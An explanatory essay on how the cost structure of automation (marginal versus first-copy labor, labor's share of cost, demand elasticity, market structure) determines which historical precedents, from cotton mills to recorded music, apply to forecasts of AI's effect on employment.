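# How cost structure decides which automation precedents apply to AI labor forecasts

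## The five precedents and the costs that set them apart

Most forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs draw on the history of automation, which means giving machines or software the work that people used to do. Economists hope that past disruptions, from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression, can help society prepare, according to *Para entender como a IA vai transformar o trabalho*, an article by the New York Times reporter Ben Casselman (2026) that the Brazilian site InfoMoney carried in Portuguese. But forecasters can agree on the facts of that history and still reach opposite forecasts.

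The economist James Bessen bases his forecast in *AI and Jobs* (2018) on the history of American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants. Machines kept reducing the labor needed for each yard of cloth, but the mills added workers for decades because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Bessen expects AI to add jobs in the same way wherever it lowers the price of something people want much more of. The writer Dror Poleg bases his forecast in *Who Will Get Canned in 2026?* on the musicians who accompanied silent films. Thousands of them lost their jobs within a few years of 1927, when films with recorded soundtracks arrived. Poleg expects a "canned" version of anything a person can do, with live human work surviving as a premium option.

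Other forecasters prefer different precedents. Teddy Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts them into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed can point to the hand-weavers whom the power loom ruined, while the patient point to engines and the internet, which took decades to spread. Among the excited, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, cites farming, electricity and cars in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. Even within one trade, the reasoning can support opposite forecasts. The programmer Kent Beck observes in *Programming Deflation* that cheaper programming should mean fewer programmers, because machines replace them, but also more, because cheap software is worth writing for many more purposes.

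The split may be because these technologies cut different kinds of cost, and human labor was in a different part of the cost each time.

### Fixed, marginal and first-copy cost

A printed novel has both kinds of cost that matter here. Writing, editing and typesetting it costs the same whether the publisher sells ten copies or a million. This is a *fixed cost*, which a producer pays once, however many units follow. Paper, binding and delivery make up the *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit, because each additional copy requires more of them.

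The cost of writing and editing the novel is also a *first-copy cost*, the fixed cost of making the original of something that can be copied, such as a book, a recording or a program. Many fixed costs, such as the cost of the printer's press, are not first-copy costs because they don't go into making an original. In *Information Economics*, a primer from the National Academies, the first-copy costs of a book run from the research through the drafts to the finished manuscript, and none of them depends on how many people will read it. Hal Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, treats constant fixed cost and zero marginal cost as normal for information goods but rare for physical goods, because nearly every factory has limited capacity. Varian's exception is the computer chip, since a plant can cost several billion dollars and one more chip a few dollars.

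The *labor share of marginal cost* is the fraction of the cost of one more unit that goes to workers. Suppose one more copy of the novel costs four dollars, and one of those dollars is wages for the people who print, bind and deliver it. The labor share of marginal cost is then a quarter. The novelist's labor is not counted, even if the novel took years to write.

All of this depends on what one counts as a unit, which is not obvious for live performance. *Information Economics* treats a play as something a company produces once and delivers to the whole audience at the same time, so one more spectator adds no labor on stage. But one more evening requires the whole cast again. For the musicians in silent-film theaters, the sensible unit is the performance, because a soundtrack could supply further performances without them.

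AI has both fixed and marginal costs. Training a model is a first-copy cost. *Inference cost*, the computing cost of running a trained AI model on a task, is a marginal cost because it recurs with every task. *Integration cost* is what a firm spends to fit an AI system to its own data, tools and procedures, and it is largely fixed for that firm. It can be large. Varian cites a study of business-management software in which the total cost of installation was eleven times the purchase price.

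### Demand, displacement and market structure

Lower costs raise employment only if buyers respond by buying more. The *price elasticity of demand* measures that response as the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Bessen uses cloth to show how a product's elasticity can fall substantially over time. People will pay a great deal for a first set of clothes, but will hang curtains only if cloth is fairly cheap. While cloth is expensive, people forgo many uses for it, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once they have the clothes and curtains, a further cut leads to few. In Tawil's example, demand hardly responds when a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. Cheaper checkout doesn't lead customers to buy more groceries, so the shop ends up with fewer workers.

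*Displacement* is the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks that people did for pay. In *Automation*, a review of the economics literature, Pascual Restrepo (2023) weighs displacement against the savings from automation. The machine also makes the product cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks that people still do. This can help workers in the same trade only if making the product still includes tasks for them.

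*Market structure* means how many firms share a market and how much of it the largest hold. It affects whether a cost saving reaches the buyer. Bessen's account relies on competition to force the price down along with the cost, and a firm without rivals has less reason to lower its price. AT&T had a monopoly on American telephone lines when it replaced thousands of operators with mechanical switching in the late 1920s, as Marketplace (2023) recounts. Information goods add a further complication, because a seller who charged only the cost of copying would never recover the cost of making the first copy. Varian finds that most of the forces in high-technology industries push toward concentration. Recorded music and software therefore combine an unusual cost structure with an unusual market structure, and a forecaster cannot easily tell which one produced the result.

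### Five episodes, sorted by cost

A *reference class* is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster takes as the starting estimate for a new one. In Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, the economist David Deming argues for using one because lists of what a technology could do leave out failed applications and slow adoption, which a forecaster who studies history has to account for. That is a good reason to study the past, but it doesn't settle which cases to use. Bessen uses manufacturing industries with fast-growing productivity, and Poleg uses in-person work that recording made scalable.

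Sorted by cost, five episodes look like this:

| Episode | What machines automated | Which cost fell | Where human labor sat before | Where it sat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | Spinning and weaving | Marginal cost of a yard of cloth | In every yard, at the wheel and the hand loom | In every yard, but less of it, tending machines |
| Furniture | Cutting and shaping the parts | Marginal cost of a chair or table | In every piece, at the bench | In every piece, but less of it, running machines, assembling and finishing |
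| Recorded music | Live playing at each performance | Marginal cost of one more performance | In every performance | In the first copy, with the few players who make the recording |
| Translation | Drafting the translated text | Cost of each new text | In every text | In checking and correcting the draft, if the customer pays for that |
| Software | Writing code | First-copy cost of a program | In the first copy | Still in the first copy, in choosing, directing and checking the code |

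In textiles and furniture, machines reduced the labor needed for each unit but did not eliminate it. A power loom still needed someone to tend it, and a factory chair still needed someone to fit the joints. The remaining work often went to different people. Restrepo notes that women and children tended the spinning and weaving machines that replaced skilled artisans.

Recording required live labor for the original performance but not for each later playing. The player piano of 1895 literally automated the pianist, but hotels and bars kept hiring pianists, according to *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. EIG regards recordings, a much less literal form of automation, as the greater competitor to live musicians.

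Software labor has always gone into the first copy, since copying a program costs next to nothing. AI now cuts the cost of that first copy. Recording did not do this for music, because the studio still had to pay a band. Noah Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, describes engineers who write less and less code themselves and spend their time working out what to ask the AI for, checking its output and fitting it into products. This work is all still first-copy labor. A program that a firm commissions purely for its own use differs slightly, because its first copy is the only one.

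Most translation jobs, such as a contract or manual, are done for one customer, so the translator's fee is both the first-copy cost of that text and the marginal cost of one more text. A translated bestseller is an exception, with costs more like a recording's. With machine translation, the customer pays an inference cost for the draft and may also pay a person to check it. If most customers want the check, translation resembles cloth, with a little labor left in every unit. If most take the raw draft, it resembles the theater orchestra, with no translator's labor left in each text.

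The hypothesis behind this sorting is that employment can rise with output where each unit still takes some labor. Where only the first copy takes labor, jobs would depend on how many originals people want, not how many copies they buy. Bessen's explanation doesn't use this distinction. It relies on demand, in a model where the price of cloth equals the cost of the labor in it, and it sets aside cases where a machine completely replaces human labor, which Bessen considers rare. The theater musicians are one of these, so Bessen and Poleg may both be right about the cases they study.

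However, cost structure cannot explain why cotton employment eventually fell, because machines kept cutting the labor in each yard just as they had before. Changing demand can explain the fall. The cost-structure hypothesis is worth keeping only if it explains something that demand elasticity does not, such as why a trade lost its workers while people were consuming far more of what it made.

### Three outcomes that forecasters run together

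Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with cost, because forecasters measure different outcomes. These include employment in the occupation, employment in the whole economy, and the pay of the workers who held the job when the machine arrived, including those who then lost it. One episode can turn out well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Accounts of the same precedent can differ because they count different workers. Knowable Magazine's *Lessons for AI from the Industrial Revolution* warns that AI could put whole sectors out of work, as mechanized cotton mills did, and the hand-weavers Tawil studies lost both wages and jobs. Bessen counts production workers in the textile industry, whose numbers grew with the mills even as hand-weaving collapsed. Similarly, Poleg follows theater musicians, while EIG counts all musicians and composers in the United States, in any venue,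 and finds more than ever, although that count isn't adjusted for population growth.

Optimists often cite travel agents, and a16z gives figures for all three outcomes. It reports that American travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000. Average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the overall average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, and the share of the whole population in work, adjusted for aging, is about the same as in 2000. a16z concludes that the agents who left found other work and that those who stayed are doing better than ever, but the figures don't establish either claim. The earnings figures compare the people who worked at agencies in 2000 with the people who work there now, and if the worst-paid agents left first, the average would have risen without anyone getting a raise. Travel agents were also such a small part of the workforce that the national employment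 rate would barely have changed even if none of those who left had ever worked again.

According to Marketplace, the telephone operators whom AT&T displaced lost earnings in the near term and many left the workforce entirely, whereas younger women with enough time could adjust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern for past automation in general, with significant hardship for displaced workers followed by strong long-run gains in real wages for many workers. The workers who gained later may not have been the ones who were displaced.

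People show the same confusion when they judge old forecasts. A 2013 Oxford paper put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation within "a decade or two", and Deming responds that the country had 22 million more jobs eleven years later. But the paper was about particular occupations, and total employment can grow while many of them shrink. Restrepo points out that hiring at firms that adopt a machine is also uninformative about the economy as a whole, because theory predicts that these firms will expand relative to their competitors.

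The cost hypothesis is about employment in the occupation. It explains less about the pay of the workers already there, which also depends on how fast the machine arrives and whether their skills are valuable elsewhere. It explains even less about employment in the whole economy, because workers who leave one trade may find jobs in another.

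## What economic theory predicts from cost structure

Economic theory makes the cost-structure hypothesis more precise. When every unit takes some labor, how much output must rise to add jobs depends on labor's share of the cost. When labor goes only into making originals, the number of jobs depends on how much money sellers have left to spend on making them.

### Labor as the whole cost

In Bessen's model of the cloth industry, labor is the only input. Output is q = A × L, where L is hours of work and A is yards produced per hour. Competition pushes the price down to the cost, so a yard sells for p = w/A, where w is the hourly wage. At $20 an hour and ten yards an hour, a yard costs $2. Mills make as much cloth as people want at that price, D(p), so they need L = D(p)/A hours of work.

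If productivity rises by one percent, the price falls by one percent and buyers purchase ε percent more cloth, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each yard also takes one percent less labor, so the mills' hours of work change by ε − 1 percent. Productivity growth therefore adds jobs only when the elasticity exceeds 1. Hours rise by half a percent at an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by half a percent at 0.5.

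Looking at total spending gives the same result. In this model, every dollar spent on cloth becomes wages, so hours of work equal total spending divided by the wage. An elasticity above 1 means that people spend more in total on a product when it gets cheaper. Automation therefore adds jobs if, and only if, it leads customers to spend more in total on the product.

In Bessen's model, faster progress speeds up the change in employment but doesn't alter its direction. Employment rises faster if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls faster if it is below 1, so the common expectation that faster progress destroys more jobs holds only in the second case.

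Bessen's example of clothes and curtains builds on an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. In the model, a consumer buys cloth for every use that is worth more to her than the price.

Suppose the values of those uses are spread evenly from zero to $10 a yard. At $8, only a fifth of the uses are worth paying for. Cutting the price by an eighth, to $7, raises purchases by half, from 20% to 30% of the possible total. At $2, people already buy cloth for 80% of the uses, so even halving the price to $1 raises purchases by only an eighth. The elasticity is 4 at $8, 1 at $5 and 0.25 at $2. If the wage stays the same, employment grows by 56% as the price falls from $8 to $5, then returns to its original level by the time the price reaches $2.

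This is the rise and fall in employment that Bessen wants to explain. Bessen proves that it also happens when the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution. Each distribution has a price above which the elasticity of demand exceeds 1 and below which it doesn't. Employment rises only if the industry starts above that price. Bessen's rough elasticity estimates for cotton, steel and cars all start well above 1 and end near zero.

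Two older explanations account for only part of this pattern. William Baumol argued that manufacturing needs a shrinking share of workers because its productivity grows faster than that of services. This fits the fall, but textile jobs multiplied in the nineteenth century even though productivity grew faster in textiles than in grain farming. The second, Engel's law, is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. If cloth had always been a necessity in that sense, demand for it should not have soared as incomes rose.

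Bessen's model also omits close substitutes whose prices are changing and new products that alter what people want cloth for. It treats the industry as a small part of the economy, so changes in the mills don't affect incomes elsewhere. Bessen says there is no guarantee that AI will arrive in markets where demand resembles the early demand for cloth. In a market where demand is already close to satisfied, automation would reduce employment from the start.

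### Labor as part of the cost

The threshold of 1 applies only when wages make up the whole price, which is rarely true because most products also need materials, energy, machines or computing. Let s be the labor share of marginal cost, and suppose that the price still equals marginal cost. If each unit takes one percent less labor, the price falls by only s percent, and buyers take s × ε percent more. Hours of work change by sε − 1 percent, so the labor saving adds jobs only if the elasticity ε exceeds 1/s.

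With a labor share of 60%, the elasticity must exceed about 1.67. It must exceed 4 for the printed novel, where wages are one dollar of a four-dollar copy, and 20 for a product with a 5% labor share.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make, $6 for labor and $4 for other inputs, and machines halve the labor it needs. Labor now costs $3, so the price falls from $10 to $7. At an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 71% more, but each unit takes half the work, so jobs fall by about 15%. At an elasticity of 2, jobs rise by about 2%. If labor had been the whole $10, the price would have fallen to $5, and an elasticity of 1.5 would have raised jobs by about 41%. The table adds a few more cases, all with an unchanged wage and the same elasticity at every price.

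| What changes in the $10 product | New price | Jobs at elasticity 0.5 | Jobs at elasticity 1.5 | Jobs at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $10 is labor, and the labor needed halves | $5.00 | −29% | +41% | +100% |
| $6 is labor, and the labor needed halves | $7.00 | −40% | −15% | +2% |
| $6 is labor, and the labor needed falls to a quarter | $5.50 | −66% | −39% | −17% |
| $6 is labor, and other inputs halve in price | $8.00 | +12% | +40% | +56% |
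| $6 is labor, and machines take over all of it at no cost | $4.00 | −100% | −100% | −100% |

At an elasticity of 2, halving the labor adds a few jobs, but halving it again removes about a fifth of total jobs. After the first halving, labor is $3 of a $7 cost, so the elasticity needed for small further cuts in labor to add jobs has risen to 2.33. If automation keeps cutting labor while other costs stay the same, it will eventually reduce employment at any fixed elasticity.

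Cost structure may therefore have contributed to the fall in cotton employment. If machines cut the labor in each yard while raw cotton stayed as expensive as before, mill jobs could have peaked and declined even as people kept spending more in total on cloth as its price fell. On Bessen's explanation, by contrast, falling prices would have reduced total spending.

The threshold of 1/s also assumes that firms use labor and other inputs in fixed proportions. This fits weaving, where no amount of a weaver's effort can replace raw cotton. In other trades firms can swap one for the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they do so. It is zero when proportions are fixed. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, gives a formula for labor demand that includes σ. Applied to a labor saving, it implies that jobs grow if sε + (1 − s)σ exceeds 1. If σ is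 0.5 in the $10 product, the elasticity of demand has to exceed only 1.33, because firms use some of the newly productive workers in place of other inputs. Alfred Marshall's rule was that the demand for labor is less elastic where labor is a small part of the cost. According to *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law*, later economists showed that this isn't quite correct, because the effect of labor's share also depends on substitution.

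Workers fare much better when non-labor inputs get cheaper. If the price of raw cotton falls, each yard of cloth still takes as much weaving, and mills sell more yards. With fixed proportions, jobs rise at any elasticity of demand above zero, as the table shows for a halving of other costs. But firms that can substitute the cheaper input for labor may employ fewer workers. In Hamermesh's formula, a cheaper input raises the demand for labor only if the elasticity of demand for the product exceeds the elasticity of substitution.

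AI can replace workers or complement them, as it does with translators, whose customers may or may not want a person to check the draft. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction when it qualifies the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when they use it more efficiently. Cheaper tasks enlarge an occupation when demand for its work is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for its workers. The paper's example of easy substitution has an elasticity of substitution of 5. By Hamermesh's condition, cheaper AI would then create jobs only if the elasticity of demand for the product were above 5, and few estimates for whole industries come close.

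A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), in which AI workers compete with people for jobs, also suggests that a demand elasticity a little above 1 isn't enough to prevent displacement. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, mostly because firms hire fewer people, though they also dismiss some. It rises by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 at 8. AI does about a third of the work in each case, so the difference comes from how much the firms grow. The simulation doesn't establish which elasticity is realistic.

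Once the labor share of marginal cost reaches zero, higher sales add no work, however elastic demand is. Even if the price falls by more than half and sales rise tenfold, the extra output needs no labor. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the published version of the same paper, accepts this but gives evidence that it is rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operators, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

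But that count may understate the problem, because an occupation can survive after machines fully automate one of its main products, as musicians did when theaters stopped needing them.

### Labor in the first copy

When marginal cost includes no labor, people can still earn a living by making originals, and a standard model of competing sellers shows how many can.

Suppose buyers spend a fixed total, E, on a kind of product, such as phone games, and N titles share that money equally. Buyers see the titles as similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, S, measures how readily they switch between titles. If one title raises its price by one percent, it loses about S percent of its sales. The most profitable price leaves the seller 1/S of the revenue after the cost of the copies. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) sets S at 4 for products in general.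 At that value, sellers keep a quarter of the price.

Each title takes in E/N, so it earns E/(N × S) toward its first copy. Under free entry, anyone can launch a new title, and people keep doing so until these earnings just cover the first-copy cost, F. Then E/(N × S) = F, so the total that sellers spend on first copies, N × F, equals E/S.

If buyers spend $100 million a year and S is 4, sellers spend $25 million on first copies. That covers 500 titles at $50,000 each. If AI halves the cost to $25,000, sellers still spend $25 million, but it covers 1,000 titles. As long as all of that money goes to workers at unchanged pay, employment stays the same, because each title takes half as much work but there are twice as many titles.

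The cost of copying doesn't appear in N × F = E/S, so cheaper copies give people more for their money without changing the number of originals. Consumption can therefore rise sharply without adding jobs, whereas in Bessen's model each additional yard of cloth takes labor.

Under the model, a trade may also lose work when it moves from one cost structure to the other. When every performance needs musicians, most of what audiences pay for music can go to them. After recording, musicians can receive only the part left over for making first copies. If that part is a quarter, three quarters of the work disappears with constant total spending on music, and spending must quadruple to prevent any loss. A forecast based on demand elasticity alone would miss this loss, because listeners may be spending as much as ever.

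These results depend on several assumptions, and some of them are weak.

Total spending on games may rise if cheaper or more varied games draw money from other entertainment, and first-copy work would then grow in proportion. Some originals, however, are made for one user rather than for a market. A firm that needs one payroll program may not want a second just because the first got cheaper, and in that case halving the cost of writing the program halves the work.

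The margin may also change. If the new titles closely imitate the old ones, buyers switch between them more easily and sellers have to cut their prices. If S rises from 4 to 5, sellers have only $20 million left for first copies. In the textbook case where sellers of identical products compete by choosing how much to supply, each seller earns E/N², and the number of sellers is the square root of E/F. Halving the first-copy cost then brings in only 41% more sellers, so total spending on first copies falls by 29%. At the other extreme, a seller whose copies cost almost nothing may keep nearly the whole price, which leaves far more than E/S for first copies. Halving the first-copy cost still doesn't change total spending on first copies if the margin stays the same.

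For AI, the most important assumption is that people do all the work on the first copy. Suppose the new $25,000 cost includes $5,000 of computing. Workers on the 1,000 titles then earn $20 million, a fifth less than before. In general, first-copy jobs depend on E/S multiplied by the share of first-copy cost that goes to workers, so cheaper first copies protect jobs only while people still do most of the remaining work. If a machine makes the whole original, that share is zero, and more titles create no first-copy jobs.

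### Firms that take time to appear

Esposito and Zhang drop several of these simplifications. In their model, AI makes existing products cheaper to produce and new ones easier to start. But good ideas are scarce, so starting many projects at once gets increasingly hard, and halving the effort of starting a title doesn't simply double the number of titles. Finished products also need workers to maintain them. In industries like software, part of the money that would have paid for first copies therefore goes to upkeep, and cheaper code shifts work from writing programs to maintaining them.

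They also separate hired work from the founder's own unpaid time, which initially makes up 80% of the cost of developing a product in their main simulation. A wave of new products could therefore keep many founders busy before it creates many paid jobs.

The speed of an improvement affects how far paid hours fall before they recover. Esposito and Zhang simulate a 50% improvement in computing efficiency together with a 25% fall in the effort of starting a project. If the improvement comes all at once and existing products take time to find more customers, paid hours drop 4.6% immediately and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to the actual pace of adoption, the largest drop is 0.23%, and hours recover just before the seventh year. After fifteen years, paid hours are 0.32% above where they would have been. If people respond to being richer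 by choosing somewhat more leisure, however, hours end up about half a percent lower, even though people consume more.

Some evidence supports the entry part of this. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10 to 20% more new firms in the industries where AI is most useful for starting one. But payrolls through early 2026 show no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this is consistent with their gradual scenario, but equally consistent with AI having no effect on jobs.

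### Teams as a fixed cost

Not all fixed labor goes into something a firm can copy. A law office, for example, pays its specialists however many clients it has. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model service firms that treat such a team as a fixed cost and buy AI by usage. The company that makes the AI model recovers its training cost through the usage fees. Replacing the team with AI therefore turns a fixed cost into a marginal one for the service firm, almost the opposite of what recording did to a theater's music costs.

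In the model, the team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for the AI. Whether the firm keeps its team therefore depends on how much it sells. Suppose it keeps 90 cents of each dollar with a full team and 70 cents with half a team, and the other half costs $300,000 a year. The extra 20 cents covers that cost only if annual sales exceed $1.5 million.

Workers also spend their wages locally, so one firm's payroll is partly another firm's sales. Suppose each firm sells $1.6 million when all of them keep their teams, but only $1.4 million when all of them cut. Either situation can last, because no firm gains by being the only one to cut its team in the first or to rebuild it in the second. If the full team costs $600,000, a firm earns $840,000 in the first situation and $680,000 in the second. Firms that expect the market to shrink can end up automating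 for that reason, and so cause it to shrink.

Banerjee and Wang show that this can happen even when wages fall and local people own the firms. But their assumptions rule out the effect Bessen relies on, in which lower prices lead customers to buy more. Every firm charges as much as it can without losing customers to a generic AI service, so the price for a given quality doesn't fall. The result fits a law office in a small city better than a trade in which competing firms pass their savings on to customers.

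### Who earns the money

In the entry model all titles sell equally well, unlike in music or books. In 1981 Sherwin Rosen proposed that earnings in such trades are very unequal because of the *superstar effect*, in which income concentrates on the best performers when one of them can serve a much larger market. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig 2021) restates Rosen's theory in a testable form.

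Each theater in the model hires one entertainer, and its revenue depends on the entertainer's talent and the theater's size. A better performer adds more revenue in a larger theater, so the largest theaters outbid the others for the best people. When a technology such as broadcasting makes large shows cheaper to put on, the extra revenue that talent brings in a large theater becomes much larger. In one version of Koenig's equation, where talent and theater size are equally spread out, pay rises with audience size to the power 2/φ, and φ falls as large shows get easier to stage. If φ falls from 2 to 1, a performer with twice the audience of another goes from earning twice as much to earning four times as much.

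Koenig derives four predictions from this. More performers earn very high incomes, with the largest proportional increase at the highest levels. Pay gaps widen toward the top. Jobs with middling pay become scarcer, and total employment falls. Employment falls because the best shows now serve much of the market and push prices down, so performers who don't get the larger audiences earn less and leave once they could do better in other work. Koenig tested these predictions on the arrival of American television, and the results were consistent with all four.

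The entry model, in which cheaper copying doesn't change the amount of first-copy work, describes a trade that already sells copies. Rosen's theory describes a trade switching from live work to copies, so the two don't conflict. The number of jobs falls during the switch. Afterwards it depends on how much buyers spend and how much of that is left for originals. Rosen's theory also implies that this remaining money is unlikely to be shared evenly, so total spending on originals can hold up while most of the people who make them earn very little.

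Economists disagree about why some performers become stars. Rosen thought stars were more talented, although their earnings exaggerated the difference. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) attributes stardom to people's wish to listen to what others are listening to, which can make a star of someone no better than the rest. AI that helps weaker writers or musicians catch up should narrow the earnings gap if Rosen is right, but if Adler is right, the gap could survive even if everyone's work were equally good.

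### How many firms remain

John Sutton argues in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* that free entry gives larger markets more sellers in only some industries. He distinguishes two kinds of sunk cost, meaning money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Technology sets *exogenous* sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. As the market grows, more firms can afford them, and each firm's share falls. *Endogenous* sunk costs are those that firms choose, such as advertising or research. When the market grows, the leading firms spend more on these to win it, and smaller rivals can't keep up. According to *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, the main implication of endogenous sunk costs is that large markets have only a few large firms.

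In the entry model, halving the cost of an acceptable game doubles the number of games. But if players care a great deal about quality, the leading studios may spend their savings on better games, which raises the first-copy cost again and leaves the number of titles almost unchanged. Workers might have as much work as before, but in a few large teams instead of many small ones, and with fewer employers to choose from.

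Sutton (2007), in *Market Structure*, reviews the research that followed from the theory, known as the bounds approach. The theory predicts a minimum level of market concentration, and the actual level can be anywhere above it. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with exogenous and endogenous sunk costs and found that most of the predictions held. The minimum was lower in markets with exogenous sunk costs and fell faster as those markets grew.

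Training an AI model looks like an endogenous sunk cost, since AI companies choose how much to spend on it, largely to outdo each other. If so, a growing market for AI need not bring many more suppliers. A handful of suppliers could keep part of the saving for themselves. The price of the finished product would then fall by less than in the calculations here that assume price falls along with cost, and demand would have to be even more elastic to preserve the jobs.

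## Long-run records of jobs, prices and pay in cotton textiles

Cotton textiles give forecasters three different precedents. American mills added workers for generations, then lost nearly all of them. In Britain, spinning machines created work for hand weavers, and a generation later weaving machines took that work away.

Making each yard of cloth still took some labor in all three cases, so whether labor goes into every unit or only the first copy cannot explain their different outcomes. If cost structure matters here, it must be through labor's share of the cost.

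### American mills since 1810

By Bessen's figures, output per hour of work in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. This implies that the work needed to make the cloth more than tripled. The number of production workers in mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic fabrics then fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

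*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017), a longer version of the same research, explains both the rise and the fall with a single demand curve. Bessen added net imports to American production and divided by the population to get yards of cloth per person. The only other variable is output per hour, which stands in for the price. The curve assumes that a few uses of cloth are worth a great deal to people and most are worth much less. Fitting it means choosing three numbers: the most cloth people would ever want, the typical value of a use, and how widely the values vary.

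The fitted curve accounts for at least 98% of the variation in cloth per person. The price elasticity of demand falls from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, when halving the price would have raised purchases by little more than 1%. For steel it falls from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Output per hour grew half as fast in car plants as in cotton mills, but car jobs grew faster. Bessen attributes this to people placing fairly similar values on a car, so that each price cut brought in many new buyers at once.

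These elasticities come from the same consumption figures they are meant to explain, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can follow almost any series that climbs quickly and then levels off. The match between predicted and actual jobs is also less impressive than it looks, because the model predicts only cloth per person. Bessen uses actual population and actual output per hour to convert that into jobs. Americans were also getting richer while cloth got cheaper, and the curve cannot cleanly separate the effects of income and price. Bessen emphasizes price because output per hour in the mills rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011, while income per person rose 30-fold.

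The choice of industries is another problem. Cotton cloth, steel and cars are among the most successful mass products in history, and a product that few people wanted even at a low price would not have left a century of employment records to study. Bessen cites research that finds the same rise and fall across manufacturing in many countries, so the three are probably not flukes, but that research does not cover services.

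Bessen ran a better test, using data that played no part in fitting the curve. If people already have most of the manufactured goods they want, computers should be worse for jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job growth about 1% a year faster outside manufacturing and with job losses of about 3% a year within it. However, the gap was no longer statistically significant once Bessen allowed for the possibility that growing industries use more computers.

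Bessen's data also help test the rival explanation for the decline, that labor became a smaller part of the cost. Labor's share of the price stays constant if the price falls exactly in line with the labor cost of a yard. Bessen finds a correlation of 0.98 between output per hour and the ratio of wages to the price of cotton sheeting, which suggests that the share did not collapse. This test is imprecise, since two series that both climb for 150 years will correlate closely even if labor's share drifts down. Still, satisfied demand looks like the better explanation for most of the American decline.

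The model does not explain the most recent job losses. It implies 98,000 textile workers in 2011, six times the actual number. Bessen estimates that productivity growing faster than demand accounts for 71% of the jobs lost since 1950 but only 35% of those lost after 1995, when foreign competition ruined the American clothing makers who bought the mills' cloth. A forecast made in 1995 with the exact demand elasticity would still have missed most of the losses that followed.

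### Hand weavers and cheap yarn

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, spinning machines had cut this to 300 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Families still wove by hand at home, and yarn was their main material. Cheaper yarn made cloth cheaper, and the number of hand weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, as theory predicts when an input that cannot replace labor becomes cheaper.

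For a time their pay rose too. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016) estimates it by subtracting the cost of yarn and the merchant's other costs from the price of cloth. Weavers earned about as much as building laborers around 1770. From the late 1790s they earned more than laborers for about twenty years, and at best two or three times as much. Some muslin weavers delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts, according to testimony in *Lancashire Cotton Industry*, a 1904 history of the trade. But weavers of coarse cloth, which people could learn to make quickly, were already struggling in 1793, when a diarist in Oldham wrote that they could hardly earn the necessities of life.

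Spinning machines mostly displaced women who had spun at home. Acemoglu and Johnson note that many of them took up weaving, and that contemporaries saw the change as fairly painless. Allen argues that the machines caused the first large-scale technological unemployment and left many families dependent on the husband's wage alone. The two views may describe different places. Displaced spinners around Manchester could take up weaving, but Allen quotes the writer William Cobbett on villages in the Cotswolds, far from the cotton districts, where the loss of spinning for the blanket trade had left women and girls with nothing to do.

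### A slower machine that still paid

William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. Weavers measure speed in picks, the passes of the shuttle that carries the crosswise thread. Allowing for stoppages, Horrocks's loom made about 35 picks a minute, while a good hand weaver made about 65.

The loom also needed a factory. Allen puts the cost of the smallest efficient mill, with 100 looms and a ten-horsepower steam engine, at £4,531, including £1,400 for the building, £750 for the engine and £1,650 for the looms. A merchant who gave out yarn to weavers needed very little of this capital, because they worked at home and he paid them by the piece.

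Horrocks's loom could compete for three reasons. A mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while Allen assumes that a hand weaver worked nine and a half hours a day, five days a week. Mills hired women, who earned less than hand weavers. Another new machine stiffened the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they reached the loom, which saved so much time that one woman with an assistant could run two looms. Two looms together made 70 picks a minute, hardly more than one hand weaver, but in a six-day week of 12-hour days they made about 60% more cloth than a hand weaver made in five days.

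Even so, the loom was barely profitable. Allen calculates that a loom had to run at 38 picks a minute for a mill to earn a 15% return, and that the mill would have lost money at 30. If hand weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, a standard 29-yard piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and the loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to be worth installing. Allen estimates that looms did not reach that speed until 1822. The high pay that spinning machines had brought hand weavers therefore helped make it profitable to replace them.

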